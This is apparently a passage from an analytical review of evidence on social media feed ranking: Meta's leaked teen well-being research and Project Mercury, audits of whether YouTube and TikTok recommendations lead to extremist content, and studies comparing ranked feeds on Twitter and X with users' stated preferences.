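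The "one in three" figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems. Facebook made this point in notes it added to the slides before publishing them, and disclosed that fewer than 150 teenage girls had answered the questions on body image. Even with a random sample of 150, the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 40%, and this sample was not random. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed for American school districts, nevertheless presents the heading alongside the survey's total of 22,410 users.

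In the company's reply, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021), its head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, pointed out that on 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, more of the affected girls said Instagram had helped than said it had hurt. The table shows five of the 12 problems. Its "worse" figures for body image and suicidal thoughts are the remainders after subtracting the two published answers from the total.

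| Problem reported by teenage girls | Instagram made it better | No impact | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

Raychoudhury also objected that the survey did not measure cause and effect. That is right, because a girl who says Instagram made her feel worse is guessing how she would have felt without it. But a girl who says it made her less lonely is guessing too, so the company can't dismiss the first answer on these grounds and then offer the second as evidence that Instagram helps.

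A second leaked presentation combined a survey of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers with interviews and focus groups. The survey asked whether they had felt or experienced anything in the past month from a list that ran from loneliness to wanting to kill oneself, and whether any of these feelings had started on Instagram. According to the slides, 6% of American and 13% of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to the app. Facebook objected that the calculation left out everyone who had had some problem but said none had started on Instagram, an omission that roughly doubled the results. Only 16 respondents had reported suicidal thoughts that began there.

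Sixteen people are too few to support a separate percentage for each country. Facebook preferred to describe them as about 1% of everyone surveyed (the exact figure is 0.6%), but most of those surveyed had no suicidal thoughts, so that figure does not show what share the sixteen made up of the people who did.

The slide headed "Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression" was based on weaker evidence. It came from focus groups with 40 teenagers whom the researchers had recruited because they were struggling. The slide described their response as unprompted, although the discussion guide included a question about how social media could harm someone with mental health problems.

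The company's notes angered the researchers who had done the work. One complained that the notes made it sound as if "I was just guessing". Another accepted that the company had to contest the causal claim in public, but asked why it had such trouble taking responsibility for bad experiences it could do more to prevent. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in May 2021 that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Later that year he told The Wall Street Journal (2021) that some problems might not be widespread but could have a huge impact on the people who had them. These surveys could not test either remark, though both could be true.

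### Project Mercury

Meta began an experiment, which would address the objection about cause and effect. In late 2019, its researchers and the survey firm Nielsen designed a month-long deactivation study of Facebook and Instagram, code-named Project Mercury. The team planned to combine surveys with records from the apps and from participants' phones, and considered its design much better than those of outside studies.

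In the team's pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to September 2020 slides quoted in the school districts' brief. Meta then halted the project, saying that negative media coverage of the company had biased participants' answers. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, asked whether coverage could really explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if the results were bad and leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about cigarettes.

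These exchanges became public in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Stone replied that Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". In Fast Company's fuller account, Stone said the disappointment was that the pilot had failed to overcome "expectation effects". Someone who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it, and report feeling better for that reason.

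The objection is valid, but it applies to every deactivation study that relies on self-reports, including academic ones, because participants know they have given up Facebook. It is a reason to design a better test, such as one that compares people who thought badly of Facebook beforehand with people who did not, rather than to stop the research. The pilot's results are hard to weigh because the brief's account gives neither the number of participants nor the size of any of the four effects. An improvement of 0.05 SD or 0.5 SD would fit the description. The pilot also measured the effect of leaving Facebook, not the effect of how it ranks posts.

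The plaintiffs say that Meta lied to the Senate in December 2020. Senators had asked whether the company could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and it answered "No". The pilot result in the brief shows that the company had relevant evidence it did not mention, but it does not by itself prove the answer false, because it concerns people who left Facebook and includes no separate figure for teenage girls.

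The underlying documents were still sealed when the brief appeared. The plaintiffs filed batches of partially unsealed Meta exhibits in late March 2026, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

### What the lawsuits added about ranking

Most of the evidence about teenagers concerns Instagram or Facebook as a whole, but some documents in the school districts' brief are about the feed. One attributes a 40% increase in daily time in the app to Facebook's switch from a chronological to a ranked feed. If that figure came from a controlled comparison, it shows that ranking had a large effect on use, but not that it caused harm. The brief also cites testimony that Meta's system scores each post separately, without accounting for the overall sequence, which counts against the idea that it plans a series of posts to change users' tastes.

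According to another internal document, bullying, self-injury and violent material was more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. An employee concluded that optimizing for visits "just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers". The ranking may be responsible, but teenagers also post much of this material and follow one another, so even a chronological feed might show them more of it than it shows adults. Comparing how much of it teenagers see in ranked and chronological feeds would distinguish between these explanations.

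Meta also tried to measure how many people had lost control of their use. In 2018 it surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and classed 3.1% as having severe "problematic use" and 55% as having a mild form. Its published research gave 3.1% as an upper bound for all problematic use. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries used revised questions and found problematic use in 12.5%. These were people who very often or always felt guilt or a lack of control over their use and also suffered in their sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity. The changes in questions and countries may explain as much of the fourfold difference as the users themselves do. In July 2026 a former Facebook safety executive testified at Tennessee's trial against Meta that the company's definition was deficient, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*.

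About two in a thousand teenagers used Instagram's reminder to take a break, which they had to switch on themselves. A former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland, California, in August 2026 that the company had rejected a proposal to turn it on by default because of its core metrics, according to *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Meta expected the change to lower those metrics, it expected some teenagers to leave when prompted, as the model of Kleinberg and colleagues predicts for people who are merely hooked.

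### Who chose the documents

Haugen chose documents that worried her, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose ones that would help them win. Among thousands of employees, someone will have written almost anything in a chat, so a remark about slot machines or tobacco shows what one person feared that day. Formal memos backed by data deserve more weight. Meta has also been selective. In 2021 it released two annotated presentations when they were already leaking, and it has not published Project Mercury.

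The selection is also uneven between companies. The school districts' allegations against YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat are less detailed than those against Meta, although lawyers did show internal YouTube documents in open court in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). The difference may mean that Meta's products did more harm, or only that Meta employed more researchers who wrote down what they found.

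A company that studies harm gives its opponents evidence, as Meta's staff have learned. In August 2026 a senior data analyst told the Tennessee jury that Meta should keep its user research internal because the 2021 leak had shown how easily outsiders could misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Documents unredacted that October describe Meta rebuffing its own staff's proposals to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. They also include a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who blames social media for the decline in young people's mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

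## Audits of whether recommendations lead viewers to extremist content

Facebook's researchers watched the site's recommendations lead one test account towards conspiracy theories. Outside researchers have run much larger tests on YouTube, which critics accused of leading its viewers the same way. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) names the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci as one of the first to argue, in 2018, that YouTube recommended increasingly extreme videos to keep people engaged.

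Critics allege a "rabbit hole" in which recommendations grow more extreme as a person keeps watching, the person follows them, and the videos change the person's beliefs. No common research design tests all three steps.

| Design | Recommendations grow more extreme | People follow them | Beliefs change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect recommendations with a blank account | Tested for new viewers only | Not tested | Not tested |
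| Train bots on political videos, then follow recommendations | Tested | Not tested, because bots always follow | Not tested |
| Record real people's browsing | Tested if the software also saves recommendations | Tested | Not tested |
| Compare bots with a real viewer's own path | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |

### Early studies and YouTube's 2019 change

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for people moving between political communities. They collected 72 million comments from 349 channels and sorted the channels into large media outlets and three other groups. The mildest was the "Intellectual Dark Web", podcasters and academics who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" entertained white supremacist ideas while disowning them, and the alt-right embraced them.

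Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed people who in 2017 had commented only on videos from the two milder groups. Of those they could still track, about 12% later commented on an alt-right video, compared with roughly 5% of people who had commented only on the media channels. Most of the 12% commented on just one or two alt-right videos. About 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on videos from the milder groups.

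People did move to new channels, but their comments don't show what led them there. Some may have watched alt-right videos for years before commenting on one. When the researchers simulated a person starting at an alt-lite channel and clicking five random recommendations, the person reached alt-right content about 4% of the time through YouTube's channel recommendations and about 0.05% of the time through its video recommendations.

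In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) analysed recommendations on 816 political channels and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated that YouTube sent viewers of every kind of channel towards mainstream outlets such as Fox News, and almost nobody to white identitarian or conspiracy channels. They also objected to judging an audience by its commenters, noting that the most popular video by the psychologist Jordan Peterson had 4.7 million views but only about 10,000 comments.

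However, Ledwich and Zaitsev collected the recommendations with an anonymous account that had no viewing history. McCann pointed out in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”* that the result therefore applies only to newcomers, whereas the rabbit hole claim is about people who have already watched a lot. Ledwich and Zaitsev thought YouTube was unlikely to treat signed-in viewers very differently, although they had noticed its recommendations becoming more specific with each video watched. The simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also left out viewing history.

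The recommendations dated from May to July 2019, after YouTube had begun to change its system. In January of that year, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting fake miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. The company said the change would affect less than 1% of videos, which would stay on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

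YouTube reported a 70% fall during 2019 in the time Americans spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, noted that nobody had independently checked the company's figures against viewers' behaviour. Outsiders cannot rebuild the earlier recommender, so an audit finding that recommendations rarely led viewers to extremist content after 2019 does not show that critics were wrong in 2018.

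Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, found that six of seven studies on extremist content implicated YouTube's recommender in creating pathways to it. This count does not settle the matter. One of the six, by Schmitt and colleagues, showed that a viewer could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks, but it did not show that viewers usually do so.

### What people watched

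One study of real viewers does include data from before the change. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos rose from 0.17% of viewing time to 0.30%. People whose political viewing was mainly far-right made up about 0.05% of users, and their number fell slightly after 2016.

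Far-right videos did not turn up more often late in a viewing session, or more often in long sessions than in short ones. Both increases would be expected if recommendations were leading people to these videos. People who mainly watched far-right channels were also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites outside YouTube, which suggests they had a taste for such material wherever they found it.

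Hosseinmardi and colleagues checked which page people had visited just before each far-right video. It was another YouTube video 36% of the time, a page outside YouTube 41% of the time, and YouTube's home page 8% of the time. They grouped the home page with outside pages and searches, but YouTube personalizes it too, so recommendations could account for up to about 44% of far-right views on these figures. The true share could be lower, since people do not always reach the next video by clicking a recommendation.

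A slow change over months would not show up within a single session. The steady size of the far-right group is also inconclusive, because people could be joining and leaving at similar rates. About 1% of the people in the centrist group in one month were in the far-right group the next.

From July to December 2020, Chen and colleagues used a browser extension to record the videos that 1,181 Americans watched and the recommendations shown beside each one. They used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke, and "alternative" channels, which air discredited views. The "alternative" category is broad, and Joe Rogan's podcast accounted for more than a fifth of the time participants spent watching channels in it.

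Extremist channels accounted for 0.5% of the videos participants watched, and alternative channels for 3.0%. Only 6% of participants watched any extremist video, and 0.6% of all participants (about seven people) accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel made up 85% of the views of extremist videos.

Most participants had answered questions about race and sex in late 2018. The researchers' model predicts that someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch about five seconds of extremist videos a week, and someone with the highest score would watch 51 minutes.

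To count rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues started with every recommendation that a participant followed to an alternative or extremist video, then added conditions one at a time:

| Condition added | Participants | Share of all video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 5.4% | 0.07% |
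| The viewer did not subscribe to the new channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

For 1.0% of participants, or about 12 people, the path ended at an extremist channel.

The last two conditions assume that subscribers would have sought out the videos anyway. But if YouTube led a man to an extremist channel in 2017 and he subscribed, the study would count him in 2020 as having chosen it himself. He might also have picked up his hostility to women from the videos before he answered the 2018 survey. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call their figures a lower bound.

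### Bots that start as copies of a real viewer

Browsing records do not show what people would have watched if they had relied on recommendations alone. To find out, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built programs that begin by imitating a real person:

1. The researchers took 125 viewing histories from browsing records of 2021 and 2022, each 120 videos long. Centrist viewers supplied 32 and viewers of far-right channels supplied 93.
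2. Four signed-in bots watched the first 60 videos of a history, so that YouTube had the same information about each.
3. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
4. The other three followed recommendations for 60 videos. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the home page.
5. The researchers scored every video by the political leaning of its channel and compared the four paths.

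Suppose the next 60 videos a person watches average 0.18 on this scale, where anything above 0.16 counts as far-right, and the top-of-sidebar bot's videos average 0.10. The difference is 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08. A positive difference means the recommendations led to milder videos than the ones the person watched.

The average difference was positive under all three rules, small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's videos. Far-right videos disappeared from their sidebars after 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on their home pages after 90.

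This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not by themselves pulling far-right viewers further right in early 2023, when the bots ran. It does not show what those viewers would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations, because the real viewers had been using recommendations too. If a man picks the most extreme video in every sidebar, a bot picking at random from the same sidebars will end up watching milder videos. The method then attributes the difference to his preferences, although YouTube recommended every video he chose.

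### Bots that found drift

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 bots for *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each bot watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds each, then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 more videos.

On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the right-wing videos recommended to the most right-wing bots moved from 0.77 to 0.79 along the recommendation trail, and the left-wing videos recommended to the most left-wing bots moved from −0.75 to −0.79. Haroon and colleagues considered these shifts too small to matter much. They were more concerned that the share of recommendations from "problematic" channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, before falling somewhat. By the end, 36.1% of the bots had encountered at least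 one such channel.

The two percentages are consistent, because if each recommendation independently has a 2% chance of being problematic, the chance of meeting at least one problematic recommendation in 20 is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. But the list of problematic channels included socialists and religious conservatives alongside white identitarians and followers of QAnon, so the 36.1% does not measure the share of bots that met extremist videos as Chen and colleagues define them.

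The results are also consistent with those of the counterfactual bots. Haroon and colleagues compared later recommendations with earlier ones, while the counterfactual method compares recommendations with what a real person watched. A trail of recommendations can get slightly worse and still be milder than what a committed viewer would choose. The comparison with a real person is more informative about the rabbit hole claim, because few people watch 100 videos of a single leaning and then accept every suggestion. Haroon and colleagues provide the better warning about autoplay, which keeps playing suggestions after a viewer stops choosing.

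### TikTok, Instagram and Shorts

A YouTube viewer can ignore a thumbnail in the sidebar, but on TikTok the recommended video starts playing as soon as the user swipes, so receiving a recommendation and watching it are nearly the same step.

Reporters at the Swedish radio programme P3 Nyheter set up eight fake profiles modelled on young voters and examined more than 10,000 posts on TikTok and Instagram. According to Scoop's *Veckans gräv 40* (2026), Nazi material and posts glorifying violence appeared on TikTok within minutes, although the profiles had not searched for anything political. The boys' profiles received much more political material than the girls'.

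In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes searching for words such as "synagogue" and "rabbi" on a new account. The results mixed celebrations of Jewish heritage with conspiracy theories. Harrison Dupré tapped on some posts and scrolled through accounts that shared antisemitic material, without liking or following anything. Within 20 minutes, antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the home feed, and by the next day they had overwhelmed it.

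Eight profiles and one account show that this can happen, but not how often it happens to ordinary users. Reporters who stop to examine a hateful post may also cause the app to show more such posts. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that TikTok devotes 30–50% of its feed to a user's known interests and uses the rest to introduce new material. TikTok may therefore show an extremist video in the first few minutes as a trial and drop such material if the user swipes past. Running the same searches from a second new account, but opening only the friendly results, would show how much of Harrison Dupré's feed came from the searches and how much from the taps.

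By contrast, *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025), an audit of YouTube's short-video feed, reports that in earlier studies of short-video platforms, recommendations quickly drifted from controversial videos to apolitical ones rather than towards extremism.

Extremist posts can also be hard to recognize. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of TikTok feeds in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, examines how far-right users attach their messages to harmless sounds that are already popular. An auditor working from a list of known extremist channels would miss many such posts.

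*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a re-examination that found earlier TikTok audits hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time. Researchers who return to YouTube later can also miss videos that are still on the site. Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025), in *Forgetful by Design?*, ran eleven searches every week for six months with YouTube's search tool for outside developers and researchers. The number of videos they could retrieve from a given period fell sharply within 20 to 60 days of publication.

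Every audit also treats the supply of videos as fixed. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* argues that platforms' incentives shape what creators produce as well as what viewers watch. If ranking rewards a creator for becoming more extreme, loyal subscribers will see more extreme videos without following recommendations to new channels, an effect that a bot starting from existing videos cannot detect.

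### Harm to a few people

Suppose recommendations lead 999 viewers in every 1,000 to slightly milder videos and the remaining one to a white supremacist channel. Average viewing would become milder, yet in a country with 100 million viewers, 100,000 people would reach the channel. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say their browsing study applies only to the population as a whole and reveals little about the radicalization of individuals or small groups. The personal history that a court examines after an attack covers only one attacker, so it cannot show how common that path is.

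The counterfactual bots are also a limited test of the rabbit hole claim. The claim is mostly about people who start out moderate, but three-quarters of the histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used came from people who already watched far-right channels. If recommendations would draw one centrist in 100 towards extremism, a random sample of 32 centrists would contain no such person 72% of the time. A better sample would include many people who had only recently started watching political videos.

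### Watching and believing

The 12 or so people whom Chen and colleagues traced to an extremist channel would have much the same browsing history whether they were persuaded, disgusted or merely curious. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of belief by reading 900 randomly chosen comments from the three communities they studied, of which only five criticized the video. This suggests that most commenters agreed with what they watched, but they may have agreed before watching.

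Chen and colleagues asked participants about their attitudes in 2018 and again in 2020. The scores from the two years had a correlation of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism, so most participants kept roughly the same position relative to one another. But a large change in the seven or so people who did most of the extremist viewing would barely affect the correlation across the whole sample.

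Researchers have run randomized experiments on how feeds affect political attitudes, but a random sample of users will include very few people close to joining an extremist movement.

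## Comparisons of what feeds show with what users say they want

An outside auditor can show that a feed contains angrier or more extreme posts than an alternative, but not whether its users mind. To find out, researchers have asked people about posts in their own feeds and compared their answers with the posts that the ranking selected. This is the most direct test so far of whether engagement ranking departs from users' interests, although it relies on what people say they want as a guide to those interests.

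### Asking Twitter users about individual posts

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets, usually about 20, in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

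The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones in the chronological feed. The ranked feed's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD in each case. Reading the ranked feed's tweets left people feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD). Users answered straight after each tweet, so the study can't show whether the feelings lasted.

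Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because they reasoned that a company that tests its feeds for retention would end up with a pleasant one. Readers instead reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey.

The drop of 0.18 SD in how much people wanted the political tweets is modest. "Yes", "indifferent" and "no" counted as 1, 0 and −1, so a standard deviation can be at most one point. The drop therefore amounts to no more than 18 in every 100 political tweets moving down one step, for example from "indifferent" to "no". But Twitter's randomized tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so for political tweets, revealed and stated preferences pointed in opposite directions.

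Some of the difference may come from which accounts each feed included rather than how it ordered posts. The ranked feed could include tweets from strangers, while the chronological feed contained only tweets from accounts the user followed. But users had found some of those accounts through the ranked feed, and their owners may have learned to write for it. This would make the two feeds more alike and hide part of the ranking's effect. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

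### A calmer feed that may be narrower

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by whether the person had said they wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten. The tweets in the new feed expressed more happiness and less anger than those in Twitter's feed, and were less partisan and hostile.

However, almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. For example, a Democrat who says they want to see Democrats sneering at Republicans, but not the reverse, will get a less hostile feed in which all the remaining hostility is aimed at Republicans. The re-ranked feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in its effect on how readers felt about the two sides.

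This analysis was exploratory and had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. People might welcome civil posts from their opponents if the pool included more of them. When Milli and colleagues changed the rule to put non-hostile tweets first among equally wanted ones, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side.

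### Comparing X's ranking with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked users about their values instead of individual posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a questionnaire on how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and pleasure, from a widely used psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on human ratings scored how strongly each post in the participants' feeds expressed each value.

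The researchers looked only at posts from accounts the participants followed, which avoids the problem of strangers' tweets. They estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of appearing in the "For You" feed, and called this amplification. They then compared the order of a person's values with the order of the amplified values, using a rank correlation from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

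Here is an invented example with five values:

| Value | Person's ranking | Ranking by amplification | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Independence | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tradition | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pleasure | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Wealth | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 24. For n values, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ n(n² − 1), which here is 1 − 144/120 = −0.2. Most of the mismatch comes from one value, caring, and without it the correlation for the other four would be +0.6. A weak negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that the feed shows the opposite of what someone believes in.

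The followed accounts' posts matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. For amplification the average was −0.150. X tended to promote posts expressing respect for rules, the security of society and tradition, and to demote posts expressing caring, dependability and concern for all people. The figures by party were:

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
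|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, replication study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values users thought X amplified | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Values in posts the user liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The mismatch for Democrats appeared in both studies. The mismatch for Republicans was close to zero in the first study and changed sign in the second, so the results better support the claim that X's ranking ran against Democrats' stated values than the claim that it ran against everyone's. Users of both parties also thought the ranking suited them better than it did.

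Epstein and colleagues appear to have estimated one list of the values X amplifies and compared every participant with it. If so, a negative correlation means that the values X generally amplifies run against a person's own, not that X tried and failed to learn that person's tastes. The gap between the parties could then arise even if X treated everyone alike, because a ranking that promotes tradition and demotes caring will suit some people's values better than others'. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X serves Democrats more ragebait (posts written to provoke anger), which the data don't show because the study measured values, not provocation.

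### Replies and X's answer

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that did not. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but under the weights Twitter published in 2023, one reply counted as much as 27 likes. At that rate, the roughly seven replies in every 100 interactions would count about twice as much as the other 93 combined, if those were all likes. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts may therefore be shown more of them, and then argue with those too.

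This explanation fits the figures, but the evidence about replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 interactions by 149 people in the 24 hours after collecting the feeds. Of these, 6.8%, or about 65, were replies, divided between the parties. The researchers also did not test the loop itself, which would require changing how much replies count and seeing whether the feed changed. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that users engage more with content they disagree with than with what they find palatable, but the paper shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up more than nine-tenths of the interactions.

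The best support for the explanation came from Nikita Bier, who left his job as X's head of product in early August 2026 but stayed on as an adviser (Hutchinson, 2026, *Head of Product at X steps down*). When the study appeared later that month, Bier replied on X that the system no longer favoured replies as it once had. He wrote, in the post quoted by 404 Media, that the system's reply prediction had been the largest source of ragebait and that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. In July, X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, or roughly 90%.

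Bier had seen data that Epstein and colleagues had not, and the admission was unflattering to X, so the diagnosis deserves some credence. The claim about the repair deserves less, because Bier had run the product and still advised the company. X published no figures with the claim, and Bier did not say how the company defined or counted ragebait. The size of the boost is also unclear. In the code X released on 13 August, a reply had a weight of 5 in general and 20 between people who follow each other, which is 15 points more but only four times as much.

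The study's data were almost two years old when X made this change, so both accounts could be right. Outsiders could check by collecting feeds again with the same browser extension. If replies were the main cause and the change worked, the correlation for Democrats should have moved much closer to zero.

### Feeds that follow users' instructions

Several of the same researchers built a feed that ranks posts by values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) had a language model score each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values, and let users give each value a weight between −1 and 1. The post's total is the weighted sum of its value scores, whereas X's formula uses a weighted sum of predicted reactions. If a user sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and the other values to 0, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets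 4 − 1 = 3 points.

In the first of two experiments, 141 people saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other using X's own ranking. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognized their own feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one slider and 61.5% if they had changed more than one. These results show that people could recognize the effect of their choices, but not that they preferred the resulting feed or wanted to return to it.

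The order of posts in these feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06 on average). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. A correlation near zero is weak evidence for that conclusion, since sorting the posts by length might well give a similar result. The system also re-ranked only posts that X had already selected for the "For You" feed, so it could not show posts that X had left out.

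Among people who could move all 19 sliders, slider settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with answers to the values questionnaire. What people care about in life overlaps only partly with what they want to read about on X. Someone may care about public safety, for example, but not want a feed full of crime. Epstein and colleagues compared amplification with a questionnaire about what people care about in life, so their correlations are weaker evidence that users are dissatisfied with their feeds.

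People also have trouble saying what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed of posts from Bluesky, a smaller network that lets users choose their own ranking. A language model then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for and about cases they had overlooked, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview and 29% the one built from their first description. People who instead received similar guidance in writing were split almost evenly between their first and second attempts. So a platform that simply asked users what they wanted might get a poor answer even from people who cared about the question.

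### Asking for good news and clicking on bad

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 react to with what they say they want in a feed. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but did not react to them significantly more often.

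Kim and colleagues counted a gap when someone reacted to low-quality news and then gave that kind of post no more than one coin. By that measure, 34 of the 38 people who reached this stage had a gap, though a single reaction in a hurried minute seems to have been enough to count. The researchers deliberately left out the four without a gap and analysed interviews with 20 of the others. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how people explain the gap, but little about how common it is. One participant had liked a conspiracy theory post once and received many similar ones.

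In the interviews, participants built a feed for an imaginary user, who could be a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They put trustworthy sources at the top, and their feeds were about as politically mixed as one ranked by engagement. This contrasts with the narrowing that Milli and colleagues found, but the different tasks may explain it. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they themselves wanted more of a particular tweet, while Kim and colleagues asked what somebody else's feed should contain. People may approve of hearing from both sides and still say "no" to most of what the other side posts.

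Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" would be "a very scary and dark reality", but speculated that many people want to see diverse posts. The two studies suggest that users' answers depend on whether a platform asks them about diversity in principle or about the posts themselves.

### Whether stated preferences are the better guide

One objection to all of this evidence is that people describe the person they would like to be. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over survey answers for this reason. Someone who asks for long articles on trade policy may be bored by them and dislike a feed that supplies them.

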